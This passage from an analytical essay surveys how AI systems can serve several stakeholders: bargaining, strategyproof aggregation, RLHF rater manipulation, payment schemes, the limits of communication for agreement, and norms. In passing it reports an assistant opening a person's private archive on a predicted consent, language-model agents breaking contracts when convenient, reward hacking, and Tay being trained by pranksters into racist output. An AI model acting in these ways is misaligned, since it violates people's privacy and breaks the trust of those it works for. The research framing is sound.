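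Powerful parties have less reason to take part. A company that can already get 70 hours has no selfish reason to go behind a veil of ignorance and come out with 50. The fairness of the veil therefore conflicts with contractualism's practical attraction, which is that self-interested companies and states could accept it without being benevolent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that fair agreements would need new democratic bodies and other political changes, so contractualism depends on much of what its advocates hoped it would help to provide.

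### Consent by simulation

Chloe never agreed to let anyone open her archive. Under the negotiation prompt, R1 predicted that she "would likely consent", and perhaps she would, but she had no chance to refuse. The assistant that made the prediction works for David, who wants the email. Hank's neighbour could also complain about the money. If he could bargain, he would presumably ask for a share of the million dollars, and nothing in the story obliges Hank to pay him one.

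The models also had to assume that their answer would set no precedent, which is unrealistic for software that runs in thousands of offices. Chloe might accept one search and still object to working where assistants open private files whenever they expect forgiveness. Universalisation, which means considering what would happen if everybody did the same, would raise this problem, but the tested prompts did not include it.

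Levine and colleagues consider actual rather than simulated bargaining especially important in new situations with many parties, and they treat when to bring people back in as a central question. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, would put less effort into involving people in training and more into making AI accountable to those it affects. They compare AI systems to unelected officials. People can accept such officials' decisions without having agreed to them, as long as the officials are overseen by democratic institutions and give reasons that others can challenge. For Chloe, that would mean a record of the search, an explanation when she returns, and someone with the authority to uphold her complaint. These safeguards would be much weaker for an action that nobody could undo.

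## Can stakeholders be kept from misrepresenting what they want?

Bargaining solutions and voting rules both require information about what people want, and usually the only way to get it is to ask or watch them. Anyone who knows how the procedure works may get an outcome they prefer by giving a false answer.

Suppose an office assistant has a bluntness setting that runs from 0 to 1. Ana's ideal is 0.4, Ben's is 0.8, and the assistant uses the mean of what they report. If both are honest, the setting is 0.6. If Ana reports 0 instead, the mean is 0.4, her ideal. Ben can respond by reporting 1, which moves the setting to 0.5. At that point, neither can do better by changing only their own report.

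Now Cara joins them, with an ideal of 0.7, and the assistant uses the median report. With honest reports of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, the setting is 0.7. Ana wants a lower setting, but any report below 0.7 leaves the median unchanged, and any report above 0.7 raises it. Ben wants a higher setting, but his report can only lower the median or leave it unchanged. Cara already has her ideal. A procedure is *strategyproof* when no party can gain by misreporting its preferences, so the median is strategyproof here.

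The median rule works because each person has one ideal point and likes settings less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. Suppose instead that Ana likes 0.4 best but dislikes half-measures, so she prefers 0.8 to 0.7. She can report 1, which raises the median from 0.7 to 0.8.

### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no design avoids the need for such restrictions. If a procedure doesn't use chance, has at least three possible outcomes and lets people have any preferences, then either one person can always dictate the outcome, or somebody will sometimes have no strategy that is best whatever the others do. That person has to guess how the others will act. The theorem covers star ratings, comparisons of answers and demonstrations as well as ballots, because it concerns only how people's actions determine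 the outcome.

Adding chance to a voting rule helps a little in preventing misrepresentation. Gibbard (1977) showed in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that every strategyproof voting rule with a random element is a lottery over simpler rules, each either *unilateral*, meaning that only one person can affect the result, or *duple*, meaning that the result must be one of a fixed pair of options. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) dealt with procedures in which people do something other than rank the options.

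One strategyproof lottery is to draw a name at random and do what that person wants. Nobody gains by lying, since a person's report matters only if their name is drawn. But the lottery can be wasteful. Suppose Ana values three possible answers at 1, 0.8 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.8 and 1. Drawing a name gives each of them 0.5 on average, while the middle answer would give both 0.8. Gibbard (1977) proved that a strategyproof rule that never wastes expected utility in this way must be a dictatorship in which the same person always decides.

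The theorem does not establish how often lying benefits the liar or how much harm it does. The designer of a system that learns from several people must therefore rely on their preferences having a structure that removes the incentive to lie, make lying harder or penalize it, charge for influence, or accept some dishonesty.

### When demonstrations are votes

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applied the theorem to robots that learn by watching people. In a *multi-principal assistance game*, the robot maximises the sum of several people's rewards while each person maximises only their own. The game is not fully cooperative, even though the robot has no interests of its own, whereas in the original assistance game all players share a single reward.

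In the case they study most closely, each person demonstrates a task and the robot then acts for all of them. One common way to learn from demonstrations is *feature matching*. The designer describes behaviour with a list of features, such as the minutes spent cleaning each room. The robot looks for a reward that would lead it to produce, on average, the same feature totals as the demonstrations.

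Feature matching has the same weakness as the mean in the bluntness example. If N people give demonstrations, and one of them wants the robot's features to come out at f, that person should demonstrate something as close as possible to

N × f − (the sum of everyone else's features)

For Ana's bluntness setting, this is 2 × 0.4 − 0.8 = 0. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration, so the difficulty of the calculation won't deter anyone. But a liar has to know roughly what the others will demonstrate.

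An earlier version of the work, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), tested this on a small grid whose squares had three features. One of the two people, here called Ben, valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. When the other, Ana, valued only the first, Ben did best by demonstrating honestly. When she valued only the third, which was worthless to him, he did better by walking a route he would never have chosen for himself.

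### Eating the lunch one votes for

A demonstration often has consequences of its own. Someone who shows a robot which lunch to order may also have to eat it. Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person chooses a demonstration to maximise

β × (reward from the demonstration) + (expected reward from what the robot does later)

where β measures how much the demonstration matters compared with the robot's later behaviour.

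Suppose each demonstration is a single choice and all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. Anyone who demonstrates something other than a favourite loses at least 1 point, which counts as β. A lie can gain them at most M from the robot. If β is greater than M, nobody benefits overall from lying, whatever the robot does with the demonstrations. For rewards that needn't be whole numbers, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. For the same argument to work in longer tasks, M must limit the robot's total reward instead of its reward per step.

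This condition is hard to meet. If M is 10, Ana must care more than ten times as much about the lunch she picks in front of the robot as about everything it later serves her. But designers usually want a few demonstrations followed by years of use.

A smaller β still helps. Fickinger and colleagues consider three voters who each name one of three options. The option with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties. Each voter's utilities add up to 1. A voter can gain by lying only when the other two have voted for that voter's second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while a vote for the second choice elects it. If the second choice is worth *b*, lying gains the voter *b* − 1/3, which is positive for exactly a third of all possible utility functions.

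Now suppose that voters also receive whatever they vote for, with β equal to 1. A voter who lies by voting for their second choice, worth *b*, instead of their favourite, worth *a*, loses *a* − *b*. Someone with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would gain 0.07 from the election but lose 0.1 by receiving their second choice. Lying now benefits voters with only a ninth of utility functions. The same geometry gives a share of 1/(3 + 6β) for any β, which falls as β grows but never reaches zero.

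Even honest demonstrations reveal only what each person likes best. A robot that saw only Ana's and Ben's favourite answers would never learn about the one worth 0.8 to both. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a second procedure, in which people take turns choosing actions and the robot carries out an action only if that person hasn't chosen it before. Impatient people start with their favourite and work down, so the robot learns their whole rankings. With *m* possible actions, the distortion is at most a constant times √(*m* log *m*).

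Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from its users. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues identify three problems. The users knew that they were training a system they could manipulate. Microsoft wanted a bot that talked like a normal person, while the users wanted entertainment. The pranksters also wanted something that other users did not, and they got it by sending extreme messages in very large numbers.

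Fickinger and colleagues write that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where abuse has consequences. That is probably right about the racist jokes, but people can get in trouble at work for unpopular remarks whether or not they are sincere, so Tay would have learned what people say in front of their managers. Consequences encourage honesty only if choosing something you don't want leaves you worse off, as it does when you have to eat the lunch you chose.

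### Raters with an agenda

People paid to compare chatbot answers are seldom affected by the answers they pick, so their β is close to zero. An and Du observe that raters become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. In the earlier example with 100 raters, the cautious answer B had the highest Borda score although 60 raters preferred A. If 21 of those 60 pretended to prefer C, the clumsy rewording, to B, A would win.

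Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two raters and two features, which we can call accuracy and humour. One rater cares only about accuracy and the other only about humour. A balanced answer scores ½ on both features, and a dry answer scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on humour. A method that maximises total reward picks the balanced answer, because its total is 1 and the dry answer's is ¾. If the rater who likes accuracy also claims to dislike humour just as strongly, the method picks the dry answer. The lie raises that rater's utility from ½ to ¾ and lowers the other rater's from ½ to 0.

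A single liar among many raters can do far more damage by claiming to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose one rater slightly prefers an answer that happens to be full of emojis. By claiming to love emojis, this rater can make the method choose that answer over one that everyone else values highly.

A strategyproof method gives raters no incentive to misrepresent what they want, but it can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorem to prove that, in the worst case, such a method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, where *k* is the number of raters. For example, 100 raters might each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to anyone else, while all of them value one other answer at 0.99. The shared answer would produce a total welfare of 99, but following a randomly chosen rater, which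 is strategyproof, produces a total of 1.

To do better, they restrict the problem. Their *pessimistic median* method estimates how much weight each rater gives each feature, takes the median weight for each feature, and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible estimates. If the system can adjust every feature independently, as the method assumes, the best policy pushes each feature as far up or down as it will go, depending only on the sign of its median weight. Raters are in effect voting on a direction for each feature, so exaggeration achieves nothing. Estimation errors leave some incentive to lie, but with suitable data it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons per rater.

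Real answers rarely allow such independent adjustments. A more thorough answer is usually longer, and in the two-rater example accuracy and humour came only in fixed bundles. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly raters feel. If 60 raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40 give it a weight of 1, the median is −0.1 and the system minimises the feature, although the mean weight is 0.34. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that welfare approaches the optimum as raters and comparisons increase, but their proof requires the median to be close to the mean.

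Preventing misrepresentation may typically reduce welfare much less than it does in the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied systems that choose between two options at a time. They proved that settling each query by a vote is strategyproof, as is following a randomly drawn person. Under the random-person rule, the welfare loss can again be unlimited, because a majority with weak preferences can override a minority with strong ones. On all four of their datasets, however, the rule lost only a limited fraction of the achievable welfare. In two of them, on kidney allocation and food donations, people differed mostly in how strongly they felt rather than in which option they preferred.

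They also proved that ordinary pooled RLHF can be strategyproof under narrow conditions. Raters must always choose the option they prefer, and the deployed system must face the same mix of two-way choices as the raters did and respond in line with the vote shares. Each comparison then counts as one vote, so nobody can exaggerate. But if raters' choices normally vary, someone who would honestly choose an answer 70 per cent of the time gains influence by choosing it every time. And if the system picks the highest-scoring of several answers, raters can gain by lying, as they could under Borda scores.

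All these methods assume that raters have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often make up an answer on the spot, especially about values. In their analysis of two datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A strategyproof method gives such raters no reason to lie, but their honest answers may still be poor evidence of what they want.

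### Charging for influence

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share one fine-tuned model, such as several hospitals in a city. The provider trains the model to maximise the groups' total reported value, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without payments, a group can usually gain by misreporting, for instance by understating how much it values its least favourite answer.

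Their remedy is a version of the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* payment, under which each group pays for the loss its participation causes the others. Ana and Ben's office-supplies robot illustrates this if we treat points as money. With honest reports, the robot makes fifty of each item, worth 50 to each of them. Without Ana, it would have made ninety staples, worth 63 to Ben. Her participation costs him 13, so she pays 13 and is left with 37. If she exaggerates her liking for paperclips and gets ninety of them, they are worth 63 to her but only 27 to Ben. She then pays 36 and is left with only 27.

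Ana's value minus her payment always equals the total value of the robot's choice minus an amount she cannot influence. She therefore wants the robot to maximise the true total, which it does if she tells the truth.

Ben also pays 13, so the provider collects 26 points. Ana and Ben would be better off without payments in this case. They would both lie to the robot, but their exaggerations would cancel out and they would keep all 100 points.

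Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, a small language model, with one group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted funny ones. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or by reporting more extreme preferences than it had. But its payment also rose, by enough that the group did best by reporting honestly in every case they tested. They tried only these two kinds of lie, and the provider chose from a fixed set of blended models instead of training a new one each time.

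A real provider would have to work out which model it would have trained without each group, which can mean one extra training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest approximations that need less computation. One reuses versions saved during the main run, but this weakens the guarantee of honesty. Another stops the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but can produce negative payments. The scheme also requires an objective that adds up the groups' values, so it does not work if the goal is to protect the worst-off group or maximise the Nash product. Participants must also be able to pay, so the scheme suits hospitals better than tenants.

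Influence can be used instead of money as an incentive for honesty. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), a platform keeps adjusting the weight it gives each worker. The adjustments are meant to give honest workers more influence or pay than they could get by misreporting.

### Several paymasters

Principals can also compete to influence the agent directly. In *common agency*, several principals independently offer incentives to the same agent, as when rival interest groups lobby one politician. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston developed the classic model in 1986. Each principal promises the agent payments that depend on what happens. The agent then chooses a single action, which affects all the principals, to maximize its total payment minus its own costs.

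Suppose the tenant and the letting agency both make offers to a freelance letter-writer who cares only about money. A threatening letter is worth 30 more than a factual one to the tenant, and a factual letter is worth 40 more than a threatening one to the agency. The tenant offers 30 for threats, the agency offers the same for a factual letter, and the writer produces the factual letter. In a *truthful* equilibrium, differences between a principal's offers reflect what is at stake for that principal, so the bids reveal much of what stakeholders would have been asked in a survey. But the outcome reflects only the interests of those who bid. If threats were worth 50 to the tenant, he would win, even if they also harmed the neighbour, who made no offer, by 25 and so brought the combined losses of the agency and the neighbour to 65.

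Finding an equilibrium is harder when the agent has private information, because each principal's best offer depends on everybody else's. In *Decomposing Common Agency*, Feng (2026) treats each principal as offering a menu from which the agent chooses. For each item on one menu, Feng works out the best the agent could do by combining it with items from the rival menus. Each principal then faces a standard problem with one principal and one agent. The separate solutions form an equilibrium only if an agent who is indifferent between several combinations can break the tie in every principal's favour at once, which is sometimes impossible. The method works best when each principal cares only about its own part of the outcome, so it suits firms selling different products to one customer better than principals who disagree over a single letter.

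In other recent models, principals can cooperate. Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena (2026), in *Contracts with Cooperating Principals*, consider principals who each have their own task for the same agent, such as schools that hire one bus company. If the schools share their records, each payment can depend on how the company performs for all of them, which makes it cheaper to deter shirking. Two identical principals can gain up to roughly *n* times as much together as separately, where *n* is the number of actions open to the agent. But when many principals differ, finding the best joint contract is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method. In *BROCADE* (2026), several principals benefit from a project that several agents carry out. The principals' values are private and the agents' effort is hidden, so the contract must encourage the principals to bid honestly and the agents to work.

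Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that models of this general type fit AI systems that delegate work to one another. A supervising system may not see what a sub-agent has read, the sub-agent's weights are hard to interpret, and its explanations may not match its actual reasoning. The assumption of hidden information therefore fits these systems well, but the assumptions about the agent's motives are less secure.

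The letter-writer wants money, but a language model may have no use for it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. The paper therefore measures how much the agent's behaviour changes with the contract instead of assuming that the agent responds optimally.

Common agency also assumes that the agent's preferences are fixed before the principals make their offers. But an AI developer is a principal that shapes those preferences in training. Everyone else can only make offers to the trained agent, so users can't compete with the developer on equal terms. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which language models faced competing principals in an online shopping task. The models' choices varied with who knew what, but stronger adherence to earlier alignment training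 could override what the immediate user wanted.

Contracts work only if the parties keep them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) reports that language-model agents broke contracts when convenient and negotiated worse deals than a simple program that conceded by a fixed rule. Forbidding breaches in the prompt, or giving the agents a reason to expect further dealings, made them more reliable but often greatly reduced their utility. The paper concludes that reliable compliance will require real institutional incentives, because both the agents and the people they work for may profit from a breach.

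## How much communication does agreement among many parties take?

People who report honestly can still disagree because they know different things. They can often settle these disagreements by talking, but a developer who wants an AI system to agree with thousands of people about hundreds of questions needs to know how much talking that would take. Economists and computer scientists have worked out some answers for idealised reasoners.

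### Agreeing by exchanging numbers

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that two *Bayesian* agents, who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, cannot disagree if they share a prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge (both know them, each knows that the other does, and so on). This holds even if neither knows what evidence the other has seen.

Suppose a letting agency's manager and her AI assistant are deciding whether to send a neighbour a final warning about loud music. They score how justified the warning would be on a scale from 0 to 1, adding two-thirds if the music is loud and one-third if the neighbour has ignored an earlier letter. At first, both think each fact is as likely to be true as false. The manager then visits the building and hears loud music, while the assistant searches the files and finds no earlier letter.

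1. The manager's estimate is now 0.83, which is two-thirds plus half of one-third. She sends the assistant this number and nothing else.
2. The assistant's own estimate was 0.33. The manager would have sent 0.17 if the building had been quiet, so the assistant can infer that the music is loud. It raises its estimate to 0.67 and sends that back.
3. The assistant would have sent 1 if it had found an earlier letter, so the manager can infer that there isn't one. She lowers her estimate to 0.67.

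They agree after two messages, without either of them describing any evidence. The scoring rule comes from Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement*, which uses it to show that one-way messages are not always enough to reach agreement.

### A limit that ignores how much people know

Aumann's theorem puts no limit on how long the conversation can take. Aaronson proved a limit, although he had first suspected that the conversation might be absurdly long, which would help explain why real people so seldom agree. Suppose two agents with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. After at most 1/(δε²) messages, their estimates will differ by no more than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 messages, however much each agent knows.

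The proof tracks the square of an agent's estimate, averaged over all possibilities under the prior. After Alice announces her estimate, Bob's new estimate equals hers on average, so the average square of his estimate exceeds that of hers by the average squared gap between them. If the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, the increase is more than δε². The average square cannot exceed 1, so at most 1/(δε²) such increases can occur.

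A conversation between Bayesians with a common prior is very unlike an ordinary argument. In Aaronson's example, two such Bayesians, Bob and Alice, give useful quantum computers a 5 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. Alice should expect Bob to move to about 90 per cent when he hears her figure. The theorem's probability of agreement, 1 − δ, also comes from the agents' own prior, so strictly speaking the theorem guarantees only that both *expect* to agree. Aaronson concluded that the length of the conversation is not a major barrier to agreement, and that anyone explaining lasting disagreement should look again at where different priors come from.

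### Many tasks and separate priors

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) dropped the common-prior assumption and applied the same methods to alignment. The model has M tasks and N agents, which may be people or AI systems. Each task has a finite set of possible states and an objective that gives every state a score from 0 to 1. In this model, the final warning is one task with two agents and four states, since the music is loud or quiet and the earlier letter exists or doesn't. Agreement requires that, on every task, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

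Nayebi's procedure takes the tasks one at a time. The agents announce their estimates, and each surprising announcement allows somebody to rule out some states. This continues until all their beliefs could have come from a single prior. They then adopt that prior and follow a version of Aaronson's procedure for many agents. The total number of messages is of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

where D is the number of states in the largest task. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, the version published at the AAAI conference, gives the same bound.

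The first term is the communication needed to find a common prior. Each agent can learn to tell more of the D states apart fewer than D times, so this happens fewer than ND times in all. Each time may take about N messages if the agents can only pass messages around a ring. The second term is the communication needed to agree afterwards. Its powers are so high partly because all the tasks share one allowance for failure. If the probability that ten tasks all succeed must be 90 per cent, the procedure allows each a failure rate of only 1 per cent.

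The second term is larger than it needs to be because Nayebi's version of Aaronson's theorem for many agents has δ² in the denominator, where the original has δ. Using Aaronson's form would reduce the term to M²N⁵/(ε²δ).

With one task and two agents, the powers of N are constants, which bounds of this kind ignore, so the bound becomes D + 1/(ε²δ²). If ε and δ are 0.1, the second term is 10,000. A task with 20 yes-or-no features has 2²⁰ states, so the first term is about a million, and each further feature doubles it. Restoring the powers of N makes the terms 4.2 million and 1.3 million, so finding a common prior still contributes more to the bound. Other constants can matter too. When agents send only "high", "medium" or "low", Aaronson's proof allows 3,072 times as many messages as the limit of 1,000, although Aaronson did not try to reduce that factor.

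A more serious doubt concerns the first stage. Suppose the warning's score also depends on whether the neighbour will sue. Neither party has any evidence about this, but the manager's prior is 10 per cent and the assistant's is 30. In the model, each already knows what the other's estimate must be, so hearing it rules out no possibilities. Nayebi's proof relies on a lemma that any disagreement soon surprises somebody, and it is hard to see how the lemma covers this case. The manager and the assistant could split the difference, but that would be a compromise, because no message would have given either of them a reason to change their mind.

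### What the hardest tasks require

Nayebi also proved lower bounds on how much communication any procedure of a given kind needs on the hardest tasks. Some of these bounds depend on the *prior distance* ν, the sum of the differences between the probabilities that two agents give each state. For the lawsuit, ν is 0.4, because the agents differ by 0.2 on the probability that it will happen and by 0.2 on the probability that it won't.

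| Procedures covered | Bits needed, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| All | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Those that leave beliefs closer together than they began | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Those that first find a common prior in a particular way, with each bit changing beliefs only moderately | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The logarithm comes from the precision required. If Alice and Bob each hold a secret number and want to agree on the average, each must reveal roughly 3 bits for an accuracy of 0.1 and 10 bits for 0.001.

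Nayebi concludes that nobody can feasibly align AI systems with "all human values", however rational or powerful the parties are. The general bound supports this only if the number of objectives or agents is enormous. For five objectives, ten agents and an ε of 0.01, the bound is about 3,300 bits, roughly as much as a short paragraph of text. For 1,000 objectives and 1,000 agents, it is 6.6 billion bits, or 6.6 million per agent. A person answering one yes-or-no question every ten seconds, day and night, would need about two years to supply that many bits.

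Nayebi gets an infeasible amount of communication by considering a separate objective for every state of the world, so that M grows as fast as D. The theorem does not show that human values have this structure. Someone who objects to false accusations against neighbours probably objects to them against colleagues too, and a system that has learned the first objection has a good start on learning the second.

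### Agents that have to take samples

Real agents cannot calculate exact expectations over a million states. In Nayebi's model of limited agents, each agent can score any given state and sample from the others' beliefs, and their messages are noisy. They still reach agreement, but the theorem's upper bound on the time this takes grows exponentially with D and with the number of agents.

One of Nayebi's examples has two agents with a common prior and a single task. They need only agree to within 0.5 half the time, while behaving somewhat like perfect Bayesians. The upper bound on the number of calculations is a 1 followed by about 19 trillion zeros. This bound applies to one procedure, so it doesn't show that limited agents need nearly that many calculations. Aaronson, who devised the original procedure for two agents, called it impractical and expected that others could improve it considerably.

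Nayebi's lower bound for limited agents is more informative. If two agents' beliefs differ only over a rare event with probability ν, they need about 1/ν samples to find the difference, so a one-in-a-million event takes about a million samples. That is a problem when people have to judge the samples. The bound is exponential in D only if ν shrinks exponentially as D grows. For the task with 20 features, ν would have to be below one in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is too small to matter in practice.

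Nayebi infers from these results that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, because sampling will miss rare states in which the system behaves badly. This inference goes further than the mathematics, because a missed state creates an opportunity for reward hacking, but the model contains no system that looks for such opportunities. A very rare event also barely changes the expected value of a score between 0 and 1, so two agents could meet the formal standard for agreement without ever discovering the event. Nayebi's advice that overseers should focus on testing the most dangerous situations, instead of trying to cover every situation equally, is sounder.

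### Agreeing on the estimates

In Nayebi's framework, each task has one objective that all agents share, so they can disagree about how well a policy would score but not about what counts as a good score. Ana and Ben could set up one task for Ana's utility and another for Ben's, agree perfectly on both scores, and still want their office-supplies robot to make different things.

Nayebi notes that the framework also covers agreement on actions, since the objective can be whether a given action is the best one. But judging which action is best requires a utility function for the task, so Ana and Ben would first have to choose one. They may not need full agreement, because a robot can act on shifting weights or on terms that both accept, even if their estimates never converge.

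Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. Aaronson points out that if two agents ignore all their evidence and both guess one-third, they agree before exchanging a message. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Aaronson's result leaves open the question of when an agreed estimate is approximately correct.

### When agreement costs less

Nayebi's main reply to the criticism that the model is unrealistic is that it describes a best case. Its agents are rational and cooperative, so noise, lies and limited computing power can only make agreement harder. In a June 2026 talk on the same work, Nayebi recommended avoiding in practice whatever is inefficient even for such agents. However, the bounds are for worst-case tasks. They show that some tasks require a great deal of communication, but ordinary tasks may require much less.

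*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows that two parties can reach agreement without a common prior. For example, a doctor and a predictive model might discuss a series of patients, learning the true outcome after each conversation. Each must only be *calibrated*, which means roughly that its predictions are right on average, even among just the cases where both parties made particular predictions. Over enough patients, they come within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of cases, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. If they discuss which treatment to choose instead of exchanging probabilities, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds when ε and δ are both 0.1.

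This works because both parties can correct their mistakes by seeing the patients' outcomes. No such outcome shows whether a threatening letter was fair. Collina and colleagues also judge treatments by a single utility function, the doctor's, so their result doesn't cover a hospital manager who cares more about cost.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) examines agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best. This method can use arbitrarily many bits even when the task could be done with little communication. The value of the action the agents settle on can also fall exponentially as the task requires more communication.

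Nayebi's conditions for reaching agreement with less communication follow from the terms of the bound. Agents who already share a prior avoid the first term. Restricting the task to fewer states reduces D. A better network also reduces the number of messages. By Aaronson's formula, ten agents who communicate through a central hub need about a twentieth as many messages as ten who pass them one way around a ring.

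Above all, Nayebi recommends a short list of objectives, either chosen for the setting or limited to something most people can accept, such as *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Shortening the list reduces the communication needed for agreement, but it can also remove somebody's protection. The tenant, the agency and the developer would agree sooner if they dropped privacy from their list, but privacy may be the only objective on it that protects the neighbour.

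## Can norms and institutions do the work of shared values?

Any list of objectives short enough for people to agree on will leave things out. Contracts leave things out too, and most of them work anyway. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that law and custom fill these gaps in contracts, and that AI systems will need similar help.

### What a contract leaves out

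A *complete contingent contract* specifies what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. People can rarely write one. A promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. The parties may not foresee such cases, or may decide that covering them all would cost too much. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a judge fill it once they know more.

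Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. Designers cannot think of everything, their time is limited, and nobody knows how to turn some goals into a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

Economists have shown that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, rewarding those parts can lead workers to neglect the rest. Suppose a clerk at the letting agency works eight hours a day, and that writing a letter and checking the tenant's story take an hour each. On a fixed salary, the clerk is content to do both and produces four checked letters. If the agency pays a bonus for each letter, the clerk writes eight and checks none. If a checked letter is worth 10 to the agency and an unchecked one 2, the bonus cuts the value of a day's work from 40 to 16. The agency would do better to pay no bonus, even though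 letters are easy to count. Similarly, a self-driving car may drive better with a weaker reward for speed, because speed is easy to measure and letting other drivers merge is not.

Another remedy is to reward the agent for the performance of the whole business. A system that tags photographs could be scored on advertising revenue, staff retention and bad publicity as well as on its tags, so an offensive tag would lower its score. This may align the system with the company, but it does little for outsiders. For example, the letting agency loses nothing when a neighbour is falsely accused and never complains.

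### Walking round the vase

A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path, but a human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk round it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that the worker's contract contains an *implied term* that if she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. In effect, she maximises her pay minus the penalties she expects.

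For a system moving boxes, a rule against breaking vases would not be enough. If the boxes contained equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, nobody would care about a broken vase, unless the vase was sacred to those same patients. Writing down all of a community's norms in advance is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, so the system has to work out what the community would condemn in each situation.

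An AI system that predicts people would condemn an action also has to count that against the action. People do this partly through guilt and shame, which can work when nobody is watching. Fines and dismissal are hard to apply to a robot, so its designers would have to build the penalty into its objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether AI systems will also need something like their own courts to settle doubtful cases.

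Language models have made norms much easier to predict. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues recall an old worry that a cleaning robot would not know which stray objects to throw away (*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, 2024). A language model can already predict that a sweet wrapper is less likely than a mobile phone to belong to somebody. But a system that can predict a norm may still not give it weight when choosing what to do, and text from the internet contains little about the customs of a particular office.

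### Why anyone bothers to punish

A norm can be modelled as an equilibrium. Suppose a household in a block of flats gains 3 units of utility from playing loud music after ten at night. The neighbours punish each offence with probability *q*, for example by refusing to take in the household's parcels, and each punishment reduces its utility by *p*. The household is better off keeping quiet when *qp* is greater than 3. If *p* is 10, the neighbours must punish more than three offences in ten to deter it.

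However, punishing people is unpleasant. If it lowers a neighbour's payoff by 1 and everyone enjoys the resulting quiet, each neighbour would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. If they all do, *q* falls to zero and the music continues. This is also an equilibrium, as long as no neighbour acting alone can make punishment likely enough to deter anyone.

One solution is a *metanorm*, a rule about how people should enforce other rules. Suppose neighbours who don't punish a noisy household have a 50 per cent chance of being shunned, which would lower their payoff by 4. Not punishing then lowers their payoff by 2 on average, while punishing lowers it by 1, so they punish. Somebody must now shun the neighbours who don't punish, but a single rule can cover every level of enforcement: shun anyone who breaks a rule, including this one. If everyone expects the others to follow this rule, and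 being shunned is worse than shunning someone, nobody gains by breaking it. Households then keep quiet, and the neighbours rarely have to punish anybody. Metanorms vary substantially between societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, so a newcomer has to learn how people enforce rules as well as what the rules are.

Nobody in this model has to agree with the rule, so norms can work among stakeholders who disagree about values if the agents respond to punishment as the model assumes.

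Institutions that sustain cooperation among people often fail to do so among language models. Researchers have tested this in *public goods games*, in which players contribute to a shared pool that benefits everyone, but each player does better by holding back. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) added a stage in which players could pay to punish one another. Punishment sustains cooperation among human players, but it produced no gain among language models of any size tested. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gave each agent 20 tokens and let it choose, every round, between a group that allowed paid rewards and punishments and one that didn't. A review, *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), reports that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated far less in this kind of game than some older types of model.

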